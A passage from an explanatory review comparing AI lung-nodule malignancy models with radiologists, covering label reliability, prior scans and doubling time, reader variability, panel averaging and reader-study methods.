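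The comparisons in the previous section used better labels. *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening* (Grenier, Brun and Mellot, 2022) contrasts the LIDC studies with the 2021 test of the Radboud network. The labels in that test came from tissue and follow-up scans, so either the network or the radiologists could have done better. Training on opinion labels, as Park and Jung did in part for their LUNA25 entry, is less of a concern if the final test uses real outcomes.

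### Cancers diagnosed years later

In the 2017 Danish comparison, doctors diagnosed the cancers an average of 20.5 months after the scan that the readers saw. The interval ranged from about nine days to 86 months, or just over seven years. A nodule diagnosed as cancer seven years later may not have been malignant when the readers scored it.

The nodule could already have been cancer at the time of the scan. A 4 mm cancer that doubled its volume every 400 days would double six and a half times in 86 months and reach about 18 mm in diameter. But the nodule could also have been an early abnormality that only later became cancerous, or a harmless scar beside which a tumour arose. Nobody took tissue at the time of the scan, so nobody can know which it was. The label records only that a doctor later diagnosed cancer there. The readers and the model were therefore in effect predicting whether cancer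 would be diagnosed later, as well as judging whether it was already present.

The two size-matched nodules that the investigators moved to the cancer group would have kept their benign label if follow-up had ended with the screening rounds. If the readers and the PanCan model had scored these two like ordinary benign nodules, the move would have lowered the readers' AUC on size-matched nodules by about 0.010 and the model's by about 0.007. Both changes are small compared with the readers' lead over the model, which was more than ten times as large as either.

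The length of follow-up matters more in studies with a short window. Under a strict two-year rule, any Danish nodule diagnosed as cancer in the third year or later would have counted as benign. One Korean study in Geppert and colleagues' review counted cancers diagnosed within a year for its main result and cancers diagnosed at any time for a secondary one. Cancers diagnosed later are probably harder to recognise on the original scan, and AUCs were lower over longer periods in the European test that RSNA describes.

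It is unclear whether a long window favours models or radiologists. Two of the PanCan formula's predictors, age and emphysema, affect a person's chance of developing a cancer later, whereas the Danish readers mainly judged how the nodule looked. This might give the formula an advantage on late diagnoses. But a cancer that takes seven years to be diagnosed was probably small at first, and the formula gives small nodules a low risk.

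For each person with cancer, Kiraly and colleagues chose the earliest scan in the two years before diagnosis. A radiologist then checked that the scan already showed a nodule matching the one doctors later biopsied. This check excludes scans taken before the nodule was visible, but it cannot prove that the nodule was malignant at the time of the scan.

### Slow-growing cancers under observation

Some early lung cancers grow so slowly that doctors prefer to watch them. Many are subsolid (part-solid or non-solid) adenocarcinomas, cancers that start in gland-like cells. A doctor may follow such a nodule with yearly scans and take tissue only if it changes. If it hasn't changed after two years, the person has no cancer diagnosis, and the study counts the nodule as benign.

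In at least one case in the study by Kiraly and colleagues, a cancer was probably labelled negative. The readers found the scan suspicious, and the software marked it negative. Because no diagnosis had followed within two years, the scan was labelled negative, so the software was scored as right and the readers as wrong. When radiologists looked at the case again, the small subsolid nodules appeared to be minimally invasive adenocarcinomas under watchful waiting. This is still an opinion, because there was no tissue to confirm it.

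Repeat scans can miss a slow-growing cancer. A 6 mm cancer that doubles its volume every 1,200 days will measure 6.9 mm after two years. Two people measuring the same nodule by hand can easily differ by 0.9 mm, so they may well judge the nodule stable.

Errors of this kind usually favour the model. A model is trained on labels made under similar rules, so it may learn to call slow-growing subsolid nodules "benign", which the test then counts as correct. Radiologists know that such nodules can be early cancers, but are marked wrong for saying so. Kiraly and colleagues suspect that this makes their own system less sensitive to these cancers, but they note that the error is hard to measure because the test labels have the same fault.

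The effect probably varies by country. Slow-growing subsolid cancers are more common among non-smokers and Asian women, and 11 of the 17 cancers in the Japanese part of the study were subsolid. A short follow-up is therefore more likely to miss cancers there than among heavy smokers in Europe or America. The Danish comparison, which had ten years of follow-up, should contain few such errors.

### Nodules that all had a biopsy

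Using only nodules with a tissue diagnosis would avoid most of these doubts. Huang and colleagues did this with NLST scans, selecting 186 participants who had a nodule of 4 to 20 mm without calcium and had undergone a biopsy. They matched people with and without cancer for age, sex, smoking, chronic lung disease, body mass index, the year of the positive scan and the screening result.

They trained their model on 70 cancers and 70 benign nodules. It measured features inside and around each nodule and combined them with a random forest, a method that averages the votes of many simple decision trees. The test set had 20 cancers and 26 benign nodules, which three experienced chest radiologists also judged, following current clinical guidelines. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

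| | Cancers classified correctly | Benign nodules classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 19 of 20 | 23 of 26 |
| Three radiologists, combined | 14 of 20 | 18 of 26 |
| Original NLST doctors | 20 of 20 | 0 of 26 |

The model's AUC was 0.92, and its lead over the radiologists amounts to five cancers and five benign nodules.

The odd-looking figures in the last row result from how the set was selected. Everyone in it had undergone a biopsy, so the original doctors had found every nodule suspicious. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the figures as "by default".

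A larger invented example shows how much selection can distort the result. Doctors assess 50 cancers and 1,000 benign nodules, find 40 of the cancers and 50 of the benign nodules suspicious, and biopsy those 90. Their sensitivity is 80 per cent and their specificity is 95 per cent. If a study includes only the 90 biopsied nodules, the same judgements have a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero. Specificity falls to zero because the study leaves out the 950 benign nodules that the doctors judged correctly and keeps the 50 that they misjudged.

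The three radiologists in Huang and colleagues' study had not chosen which nodules to biopsy. But radiologists learn the same warning signs and use the same guidelines, so a benign nodule that misled one is likely to mislead another. The model had no part in choosing the cases, so the set is missing any benign nodules that it would have misclassified but a doctor would not. This favours the model. If doctors had instead biopsied the nodules that the model rated as suspicious, the model's specificity would have been zero.

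The model had also trained on 140 nodules selected in the same way, which gave it a second advantage. It could learn what separates cancers from benign nodules that look like cancers, whereas radiologists learn mostly from ordinary patients. Models without such training have done badly on biopsied nodules too, as Li and colleagues found in the Vanderbilt patients.

Suitable training does not guarantee good results. Zhang and colleagues' network learned from about as many biopsied nodules as Huang and colleagues' model, but its accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for Huang's. The difference may come from the nodules or the method, but chance could also have had a large effect, because Huang's test included only 20 cancers. The true sensitivity of Huang's model could be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent, and the radiologists' from about 46 to 88 per cent.

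Other studies contain some selection of this kind. For the American part of their study, Kiraly and colleagues began with all 54 available NLST cases in which a biopsy had found no cancer. Where possible, they also chose cancers that had originally led to less urgent follow-up and benign nodules that had led to more urgent follow-up. They did this to make the cases difficult for doctors, which did not necessarily make them difficult for the software. The accuracy of the unaided readers in that study should therefore not be taken as typical of screening or compared directly with the software's.

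### Matching a cancer to its nodule

Trial records can reliably show who had cancer without showing which nodule was the tumour. The NLST recorded the diagnosis, its year and the affected lobe for each participant, but a participant may have had three nodules in that lobe.

In *Malignancy estimation of Lung-RADS criteria for subsolid nodules on CT*, an experienced radiologist picked the nodule most likely to be the diagnosed cancer and graded the match from 0 to 4. A grade of 0 meant that the first scan showed nothing in the tumour's lobe, and 2 meant that no decision was possible. For a grade of 3 or 4, the nodule had to be in the tumour's lobe and look very suspicious, with signs such as spiculation. Grade 4 also required a scan from the year of diagnosis, while grade 3 applied when the diagnosis came more than a year after the last scan.

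This makes the reference standard depend partly on opinion, though it seems to rest on tissue. If the lobe contains a smooth nodule and a spiculated one, the radiologist will probably label the spiculated one as the cancer. A reader in a later study will probably give it the higher score for the same reason, and will get credit whether or not it was the tumour. A study that kept only the most certain matches would also lose many cancers that looked harmless, which readers tend to miss. Both effects favour readers over a formula that depends mostly on size. They may also help a deep network, which can learn to recognise spiculation, so it is less certain whether they favour readers over a network.

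The problem disappears when the tumour's lobe contains only one nodule, and it is smaller when a scan from shortly before the diagnosis shows an obvious mass that investigators can trace back to earlier scans. *Designing UNICORN* also reduces it by taking benign nodules only from people without lung cancer. This keeps wrongly matched tumours out of the benign group, although a benign nodule in someone with cancer could still be labelled as the cancer. In such a test, however, a scorer never has to choose between a tumour and a benign nodule in the same person.

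### Overdiagnosis and the benefit of treatment

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would not have caused symptoms or death in the person's lifetime, either because it grows very slowly or because the person dies of something else first. It differs from a false alarm because the pathologist's diagnosis is correct, but the person still undergoes surgery and its risks without benefit. Death from other causes is common among people who attend screening, because smoking also damages the heart and blood vessels. In the NELSON trial, about as many participants died of cardiovascular disease as of lung cancer over ten years, according to Grenier and colleagues.

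Overdiagnosis also makes labels depend on how each hospital manages nodules. Suppose two people have identical slow-growing subsolid cancers. One hospital operates, the pathologist finds adenocarcinoma, and the nodule counts as malignant. The other keeps watching, and after two years the nodule counts as benign. Judged against these labels, a model that gave both nodules the same score would be right about one and wrong about the other.

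This difficulty would remain even with better pathology, because a diagnosis does not show what treatment would achieve. Three people might each have a 10 mm cancer. The first person's has already spread, so finding it now changes little. Surgeons can cure the second person's this year but probably not next year. The third person's would never have caused trouble. All three cancers count equally in an AUC, but only the second person gains much from an early diagnosis. A scorer who ranked the second person's tumour high and the third person's low would get a lower AUC for giving the third a low rank, even though the ranking served both patients well.

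Kiraly and colleagues also discuss the minimally invasive cancers that their labels may have missed. They suggest that if screening is meant to reduce deaths from lung cancer and give people more years in good health, mislabelling these tumours may matter less than missing a cancer usually would.

To measure the benefit of early treatment directly, investigators would have to know how long each person would have lived with it and without it, but they can observe only one of these outcomes. Randomised trials compare groups instead. The NLST could therefore show that screening reduced deaths from lung cancer, but not which participants' nodules were worth finding.

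## Prior scans and nodule growth

Follow-up scans often determine whether a nodule is labelled benign or malignant. From a person's second screening round onwards, radiologists already have some of this evidence when they decide what to do, because a prior scan shows whether a nodule is new, growing or unchanged. Most comparisons with computer models have left out prior scans, including LUNA25, whose readers saw one scan per patient. In a 2019 study by Google, the model beat six radiologists when neither side had prior scans, but only matched them when both did.

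### Volume doubling time

A cancer grows because its cells keep dividing, whereas an old scar stays much the same. Doctors express the speed of growth as the volume doubling time (VDT), the number of days a nodule takes to double in volume. If the volume changes from V1 to V2 in t days, then:

VDT = t × ln 2 / ln(V2 / V1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The volume of a round nodule is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so two diameters are enough for the calculation. Suppose a nodule grows from 6 to 7 mm in a year:

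1. The volume ratio is (7/6)³ = 1.59, an increase of 59 per cent.
2. The logarithm of 1.59 is 0.462, and ln 2 is 0.693.
3. The doubling time is 365 × 0.693 / 0.462, or about 547 days.

The NELSON trial used doubling times to sort growing nodules of 100 to 300 mm³, which are roughly 6 to 8 mm across. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* gives the cancer risk for each group:

| Volume doubling time | Risk of cancer |
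|---|---|
| More than 600 days | 0.8% |
| 400 to 600 days | 4% |
| 400 days or less | 9.9% |

The nodule in the example would have a risk of about 4 per cent. Nodules in the fastest-growing group had 12 times the risk of those in the slowest, although all were similar in size. Growth can therefore help separate cancers from benign nodules in a size-matched set, where current size is of little use.

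About nine in ten of the fastest-growing nodules were not cancer. According to *Solitary pulmonary nodule and the surgeon*, infection or inflammation is the usual cause when a nodule doubles in less than 20 days. Nodules that take more than 400 days to double are usually benign, but some subsolid adenocarcinomas take as long as 1,346 days.

### Measurement error in small nodules

A small error in diameter produces a large error in volume. Suppose a nodule is 6 mm across and not growing, but the first measurement is 5.8 mm and the second 6.3 mm. Its volume seems to have risen by 28 per cent. The apparent doubling time is 1,020 days if the scans were a year apart, which would cause little concern, but 254 days if they were three months apart, which is well within NELSON's highest-risk group. In a 15 mm nodule, the same half-millimetre difference would change the volume by only about 10 per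 cent.

To avoid such false alarms, NELSON and several later programmes counted a nodule as growing only if its volume had increased by at least 25 per cent. One study suggested that 15 per cent might be enough, but its participants all had their scans on the same machine, and the same radiologists measured the nodules with the same software. The Australian programme kept the 25 per cent threshold because its scans come from many sites.

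Whether a nodule counts as growing can also depend on how it is measured. Under the Australian rules, the nodule that grew from 6 to 7 mm counts as growing if software measures its volume, but as stable if a radiologist has to measure its diameter by hand, because the diameter has not increased by more than 1.5 mm.

Growth is easy to miss over short intervals. A 10 mm cancer that doubles in volume every 200 days would reach only 11.1 mm in three months. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* cites a study of 76 cancers found at screening, with a median diameter of 10 mm, in which only 7 per cent had grown measurably after three months. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations from 2025, nevertheless calls for a repeat scan after three or six months for solid nodules of 100 to 500 mm³. A repeat scan that soon can reveal fast growth, but a lack of growth is only weak evidence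 against cancer.

### How well growth identifies cancers

Doubling time alone is a moderately good test for cancer. *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules* reports an AUC of 0.793 for 115 nodules from first screening scans. A cut-off of 600 days identified 16 of the 26 cancers and correctly classified 88 per cent of the benign nodules.

Bodard and colleagues found that how growth is expressed greatly affects how well it predicts cancer. On pairs of NLST scans, doubling time had an AUC of 0.441, worse than guessing, while its reciprocal, which is larger for faster growth, had an AUC of 0.924. Much of the difference arises because shrinking nodules have negative doubling times. Ranking nodules from the shortest doubling time to the longest therefore puts shrinking nodules ahead of the fastest-growing ones. Ranking them from the largest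 reciprocal to the smallest puts the shrinking nodules last.

Their own model, which scores a single scan, did better still. Its score on the later scan of each pair had an AUC of 0.992, and the change in its score between the two scans had an AUC of 0.989. Prior scans might still help a good model, even though the change in score did no better than the later score alone. Many of the tumours were probably easy to recognise by the time of the later scan, and a network that compares the two images directly might get more from them than a change in score, which is a crude summary.

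Radiologists use more than measured growth to judge cancer risk. ecancer's *Cancer risk in nodules detected at follow-up lung cancer screening CT* (2021) describes a study by Hammer and Byrne of 185 patients who had a prior scan. The Lung-RADS categories that radiologists had assigned in ordinary practice predicted cancer better than volume measurements did. Applying the Lung-RADS rules strictly would have moved some cancers to a lower category, so the radiologists were sometimes right to depart from them.

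### Google's model and six radiologists

Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues (2019), most of them at Google, described the model in *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning*. It has three parts:

- One network analyses the whole scan.
- A second network looks for regions that may contain cancer.
- A third combines the output of the whole-scan network with features from two suspicious regions and calculates the person's risk of cancer.

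The third network also receives the matching region from the prior scan, or zeros if there is no prior scan.

Ridley reports in *Google AI accurately assesses CT lung screening scans* that Google trained and tested the model on 42,290 NLST scans from 14,851 people, of whom 578 had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within a year. The developers used data from 70 per cent of the people for training, 15 per cent for tuning and 15 per cent for testing. On the 6,716 test cases, the model had an AUC of 0.944. It did about as well on 1,139 cases from an American hospital, but only 27 of those were cancers.

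In two reader studies, six American radiologists with an average of eight years' experience assigned Lung-RADS categories. The investigators set matching thresholds for the model.

The first study covered 507 patients, with one scan each. The model had only the images, while the radiologists also had the patients' clinical histories. The model outperformed all six radiologists, with a false positive rate 11 percentage points lower and a false negative rate 5 points lower. Ridley attributes these reductions to the study with prior scans, but according to the paper's abstract, they come from the one without.

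In the second study, of 308 patients, the model and the radiologists also had a scan from the previous year, and they performed similarly. As with the earlier "comparable" results, this does not prove that they were equally good. Colin Jacobs and Bram van Ginneken of Radboudumc replied that the claim that the model performed similarly to or better than radiologists was too strong, and that the model needed further validation (Radboudumc, 2019).

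### Why the model's lead disappeared

The obvious explanation is that radiologists gain more from prior scans than the model does, since they routinely compare scans. The cases also differed. People whose cancer was found in the first screening round had no earlier screening scan, so the second study could not include them. Aslani, Alluri and colleagues, in *Enhancing Cancer Prediction in Challenging Screen-Detected Incident Lung Nodules*, note that first-round cancers are typically larger and easier to identify than those that appear later. The model may also have used the prior scans poorly. It aligned the two scans only roughly and compared them after its earlier layers had discarded some of the spatial detail, so it could easily have missed a 1 mm change in diameter.

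Bodard and colleagues later tested their model on many of the same patients, using one scan per person even where the radiologists had two. This provides a rough check on how difficult the cases were. Their AUCs for the radiologists and their own model, with Ridley's figures for Google's model, are:

| | Study without prior scans | Study with prior scans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six radiologists | 0.885 | 0.893 | +0.008 |
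| Google's model | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Bodard and colleagues' model (always one scan) | 0.976 | 0.967 | −0.009 |

The changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows, because radiologists using Lung-RADS assign patients to only a few categories and many pairs of patients are therefore tied. The AUC calculation counts a tie as half right, which lowers the radiologists' AUC relative to that of a model with finely graded scores.

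The single-scan model scored slightly lower in the second study, which suggests that the patients were a little harder to classify. The radiologists still improved slightly, so the prior scans probably helped them. If the harder cases would otherwise have lowered their score by 0.009 as well, the prior scans raised it by about 0.017. Google's model also had the prior scans, but its score fell about three times as much as the single-scan model's. This suggests that it lost most of its lead over the radiologists because the cases were harder and it used the prior scans poorly, rather than because the radiologists improved greatly.

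But the evidence for this is weak. Changes of 0.01 could be due to chance, and an AUC close to 1 can't rise much further. Bodard and colleagues also left out some patients, including those whose only malignant nodules were ground-glass. The second set may also have been harder for one model than for the other.

Separating the explanations properly would require both the radiologists and the model to score the same patients twice, with and without the prior scan. Google could test the model this way without new data by replacing the prior scans with zeros. Ardila and colleagues published the raw scores from both studies, so others could at least compare results for any patients who were in both.

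### Adding a prior scan to a network

A later study from Radboudumc, *Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* (Venkadesh, Aleef and colleagues, 2023), shows that networks can benefit from prior scans. The researchers trained a network on 10,508 NLST nodules, 422 of them malignant, to estimate the risk of cancer within three years. According to Grand Challenge's *Deep learning to estimate pulmonary nodule malignancy risk*, the network takes as input the current and prior scans, the nodule's position on each, and the time between them. It can therefore distinguish growth over three months from the same growth over two years.

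They tested it on size-matched nodules from two European trials, with scans one year apart in the Danish trial and two years apart in the Italian one:

| | Danish: 43 cancers, 86 benign | Italian: 42 cancers, 84 benign |
|---|---|---|
| Network with current and prior scan | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Network with current scan only | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| PanCan model | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The two-scan network performed statistically significantly better than the single-scan network in both sets (p = 0.002 and p = 0.01). A prior scan can help in cases like that of a 78-year-old Italian participant, whose part-solid nodule had not changed in two years. According to RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Performs Better at Classifying Lung Nodules*, the single-scan network rated the nodule high-risk, the two-scan network rated it low-risk, and the man was not diagnosed with lung cancer during the trial.

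The single-scan network was an existing model rather than the new one with its prior scan removed, so differences in design or training may account for some of the gain. Growth also affects the labels, because doctors are more likely to biopsy a growing nodule and so to diagnose a fast-growing cancer within three years than a slow-growing one. A network that detects growth may therefore partly be predicting which nodules doctors will investigate.

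The PanCan model's AUCs are low partly because of the size matching, but its formula also has no term for growth. The Australian programme uses the model only for first scans and advises against it when a prior scan is available.

The study compared only models and included no radiologists. Adding the prior scan raised the network's AUC by about 0.05, but radiologists might gain more or less from the same scans.

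### Radiologists with the same series of scans

Aslani and colleagues compared a network with radiologists who had the same series of scans. They selected 100 NLST participants, 25 with cancer and 75 without, whose nodules measured 5 to 10 mm on the first scan. Half the people in each group had spiculated nodules, so neither size nor spiculation helped much in distinguishing the two groups. Two radiologists with about ten years' experience read the cases twice, four weeks apart, once with three yearly scans side by side and once with only the first and last.

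| | Three scans | First and last scan |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Radiologist 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The middle scan made almost no difference to performance. With only 25 cancers, the study could easily have missed a true AUC difference of 0.1 between the network and a radiologist. The network was also at a disadvantage because only 85 cancers were left for training after the investigators removed the test cases. Even the PanCan model, which ignores growth, had an AUC of 0.80 in this study.

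Their larger experiment, which did not include radiologists, compared versions of the network on 265 people with cancer and 265 without. The version given three scans had an AUC of 0.88, and the one given only the latest scan had an AUC of 0.83. This gain is about the same as in the Radboud study.

### Newer networks that use several scans

Several recent models analyse a series of scans, which may be irregularly spaced. *Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (2025) describes a system that chooses among eight models for each patient. Two of the eight, TD-ViT and DLSTM, use successive scans, so the system can choose them only for patients with more than one scan. TD-ViT is a transformer that accounts for when each scan was made. DLSTM is a recurrent network, which processes the scans in order and carries information forward from one to the next.

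*Radiomics for Dynamic Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in USPSTF-Ineligible Patients*, from October 2025, extends the idea to people who do not qualify for screening in the United States, such as light smokers and people who have never smoked. Its model measures changes in the nodule and the surrounding lung, and updates the person's risk with each scan. It was more accurate than the PanCan model and a deep network that used one scan. The study was small and took place at a single centre, and people had to outline the nodules by hand.

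*NAMD* (2026) trained a network on pairs of scans taken a year apart, to get some of the benefit of a second scan without waiting for one. From a first scan and the patient's records, the network generates an image of how the nodule might look a year later, which helps predict whether the nodule is malignant. The generated image can reflect how similar nodules grew in other people, but it contains no new observation of this patient's nodule. If two nodules look the same on the first scan and only one will grow, the method cannot tell them apart unless the patients' records differ in a relevant way.

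### First and later screening rounds

Comparing models with radiologists on single scans is most relevant to a person's first screening round, when there is usually no earlier scan. Someone who attends every year from 50 to 80 could have 31 screening scans, 30 of them with at least one earlier scan available. Most decisions about nodules in a long-running programme will therefore involve prior scans.

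Some nodules in later rounds are new and have only one measurement, which is not enough to calculate a doubling time. But the prior scan sets an upper limit on it. If a nodule is 6 mm across now and was less than 3 mm a year ago, its volume has increased more than eightfold. That is more than three doublings in 365 days, so the doubling time is less than 122 days.

New nodules appeared in 5 to 7 per cent of participants in each later round of NELSON, according to *A multi-view CNN model to predict resolving of new lung nodules*, a 2025 study of a network that predicts which new nodules will disappear. About 55 per cent of the new nodules disappeared on later scans, and 4 per cent were cancers. *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe* states that a new nodule is more likely to be cancer than one of the same volume found in the first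 round. It recommends referral for new nodules of at least 200 mm³ (about 7 mm across).

On a single scan, a 6 mm nodule that appeared within the past year may look the same as one that has been there for ten years. Neither a radiologist nor a model could then give them different scores, although their risks differ. With prior scans, both radiologists and models should do better than they did in LUNA25, and the model's lead of 0.08 could grow, shrink or disappear.

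The existing studies do not settle which is more likely. Google's model and Aslani and colleagues' network did about as well as radiologists when the models and radiologists all had prior scans, but both models are several years old. Bodard and colleagues' newer model used one scan and still had a higher AUC than radiologists with two. At thresholds matched to the Lung-RADS categories, it was also more sensitive and more specific, except for its sensitivity at category 4B. However, its developers had trained it on other NLST scans, and the test included tumours much larger than the 5 to 15 mm nodules in LUNA25.

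## The radiologists in the studies and their working conditions

LUNA25's radiologists had no prior scans and knew almost nothing about the patients, and they scored nodules that somebody else had already marked. The model outperformed the average performance of 65 radiologists. A specialist, or several radiologists judging together, might have done better on the same nodules.

### How much readers differ

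On the size-matched nodules in the 2017 study, the eleven readers' AUCs ranged from 0.771 to 0.881. The best reader was almost as far ahead of the worst (0.110) as the average reader was ahead of the PanCan formula (0.113). Van Riel and colleagues give these individual results, in which readers 1 to 4 are the radiologists and the rest are trainees and lung specialists:

| Reader | Random benign nodules | Size-matched benign nodules |
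|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.902 | 0.797 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.930 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.950 | 0.771 |
| 7 | 0.881 | 0.846 |
| 8 | 0.860 | 0.783 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.786 |
| 10 | 0.896 | 0.813 |
| 11 | 0.915 | 0.830 |

Reader 6 was the best of the eleven on random nodules and the worst on size-matched ones. The PanCan formula shows the same pattern, so reader 6 may have relied heavily on size, though the study did not test this. The readers' rankings on the two sets have a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Without reader 6 it rises to 0.53, so readers who are good on one set tend to be good on the other, but with large exceptions.

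Experience helped on average but did not reliably predict how well an individual reader did. The four radiologists, who had more than ten years of chest CT reading, intensive research training or both, averaged 0.04 higher than the others on the size-matched nodules. Readers 7 and 11, from the less experienced group, did better than two of the four radiologists.

LUNA25's readers probably varied at least as much. Three of the 65 matched or beat the model's AUC of 0.78, while the average was 0.70. If the readers' AUCs followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 0.05, and two thirds of the readers would fall between 0.65 and 0.75. Of the 71 finishers named on LUNA25's website, 63 work in Europe and one in the United States. Some work in university hospitals and others in general hospitals or private practice, and all chose to take part.

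AUCs do not show how often two readers would treat the same patient differently. Kim, Oke and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT*, measured this with six radiologists and six lung specialists, who estimated the risk of 300 nodules. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if readers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

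| Estimated risk of cancer | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.50 |
| 5 to 30% | 0.21 |
| 31 to 65% | 0.11 |
| Above 65% | 0.54 |

Some of the drop in the middle is unavoidable, because a reader can leave a middle category in two directions. Even so, the readers agreed least about the nodules for which the next step is hardest to choose. (They agreed more once they had seen a computer model's score.)

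### The average reader and the panel

When readers disagree, combining their judgements can cancel errors. Suppose two readers score two cancers and two benign nodules:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer A | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Cancer B | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Benign nodule C | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Benign nodule D | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each reader puts one of the four cancer–benign pairs in the wrong order. Reader 1 scores cancer B below nodule C, and reader 2 scores cancer A below nodule D. The averaged scores put all four pairs in the right order. A model that ordered three pairs correctly and tied on the fourth would have an AUC of 0.875, which is higher than either reader's AUC but lower than that of their averaged scores.

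The gain depends on the readers making different mistakes. If reader 2 had given the same scores as reader 1, averaging would have changed nothing. For a panel of n equally good readers with bell-shaped scores and an individual AUC of 0.70, the panel's AUC is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.70) / √(r + (1 − r)/n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between two readers' scores among the cancers, and likewise among the benign nodules. The formula gives these values:

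| Readers in the panel | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

If the correlation were 0.3, five average radiologists together would outperform LUNA25's winning model, but if it were 0.5, even all 65 together would fall just short. The correlation cannot be determined from the published AUCs, so it is unclear whether the model would beat a panel. The organisers could find out from the scores they already have.

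In the 2017 study, some readers used only the lower end of the 0 to 100 scale and others spread their scores widely. A plain average of their scores would give the most influence to the readers with widely spread scores, whether or not they were the most accurate. Converting each reader's scores to ranks before averaging would prevent this.

Small panels of readers are realistic, at least in breast screening. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 mammograms that two radiographers and then two radiologists had read. A lung programme with two readers per scan would get part of the gain in the table, though readers who discuss a case, or consult a third when they disagree, may do better or worse than a simple average. The comparisons with computer models mostly leave out such arrangements. In the study by Bodard and colleagues,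 four radiologists read every scan, but the published AUC of 0.89 is the mean of their individual AUCs.

### From the readers in a study to other radiologists

Investigators want to draw conclusions about radiologists who did not take part, and about nodules that nobody scored. Van Riel and colleagues used the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method for this. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a reader's AUC on all N nodules.
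2. Remove one nodule and calculate the AUC again.
3. Combine the two into a "pseudovalue" for that nodule: N × (AUC with all nodules) − (N − 1) × (AUC without this one).
4. Repeat this for every nodule and every reader, and for the model.
5. Use an analysis of variance to split the variation among the pseudovalues into parts due to readers, nodules, the methods under comparison, and combinations of these.
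6. Check whether the difference between the methods is larger than a fresh draw of both readers and nodules would be likely to produce.

Nodules that a reader misjudges get low pseudovalues, as the five-nodule example from the introduction shows. Removing the benign nodule scored 20, which outranked a cancer, raises the AUC from 0.833 to 1, so that nodule's pseudovalue is 5 × 0.833 − 4 × 1 = 0.17. Removing the benign nodule scored 5, which was ranked correctly, lowers the AUC from 0.833 to 0.75, so its pseudovalue is 1.17. A nodule with low pseudovalues for all readers is hard, whereas low pseudovalues for only one reader reflect that reader's own difficulty.

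The Obuchowski-Rockette method works directly with the AUCs. Their errors are correlated because all the readers scored the same nodules, and the method estimates how strongly. Kim and colleagues treat the two methods as one. Both methods avoid counting 11 readers' scores for 300 nodules as 3,300 independent pieces of evidence, which would make almost any difference look certain.

Adding readers reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of readers, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of nodules. If the standard deviation between readers is 0.05, the choice of readers adds a standard error of about 0.025 to the average of four readers (0.05/√4), but only 0.006 to the average of 65. Peeters and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74 for their average radiologist, which implies a total standard error of about 0.023. Nearly all of it must come from the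 choice of nodules, so another 65 radiologists would hardly have narrowed the interval, whereas more cancers would have.

These methods support conclusions about readers and nodules similar to those in the study. They treat the readers as a random sample from a larger group, but volunteers are never quite a random sample. Adding more readers also does not correct for something that affected all of them, such as their working conditions.

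### Reading for a study and reading for a patient

A radiologist in a hospital has to find a nodule, decide whether to report it and recommend what to do about it. In LUNA25 and the 2017 study, the organisers had already marked the nodules. Readers therefore couldn't overlook them, but they also had to give a considered score to spots that they might have dismissed in a second at work. Their decisions didn't affect any patient's care, so a missed cancer harmed nobody and a false alarm didn't add to a clinic's workload.

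The 0 to 100 scale also differed from normal practice, in which radiologists choose between a few categories. Readers in a study have little time to learn a finer scale. Kim and colleagues, for example, gave their readers 17 practice cases and an hour's training with the software. Using only part of the scale doesn't lower a reader's AUC as long as the reader ranks the nodules in the right order, but rounding the scores can, because it creates ties, as the Lung-RADS categories did in Google's study.

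### Expecting many cancers

Cancers made up a third of the nodules in LUNA25 and half of those in the study by Kim and colleagues, who told their readers that cancers were more common than in ordinary practice. Knowing this may lead readers to raise all their scores, which puts more nodules above the threshold but does not change the AUC. Or it may lead them to look harder, which could change the order of the scores and hence the AUC.

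In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) tested whether the number of abnormal images radiologists expect affects how they read. Twenty-two experienced radiologists each read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, 15 of which were abnormal. Before each reading, the investigators told them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images, or gave no number. When the radiologists expected more abnormal images, they spent longer on each one and their eyes stopped at more places. Their accuracy, measured by ROC analysis (the method behind the AUC), did not change significantly.

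Van Riel and colleagues cite this result to argue that the high share of cancers in their own study mattered little, but it is rather weak support. The lowest number the radiologists heard was 9 out of 30, or 30 per cent, which is about the share of cancers in the 2017 comparisons and at least ten times the share in the NLST. With 22 people in three groups, the study could also have missed a moderate effect, and its readers were looking for lesions on X-rays rather than judging nodules already marked on CT.

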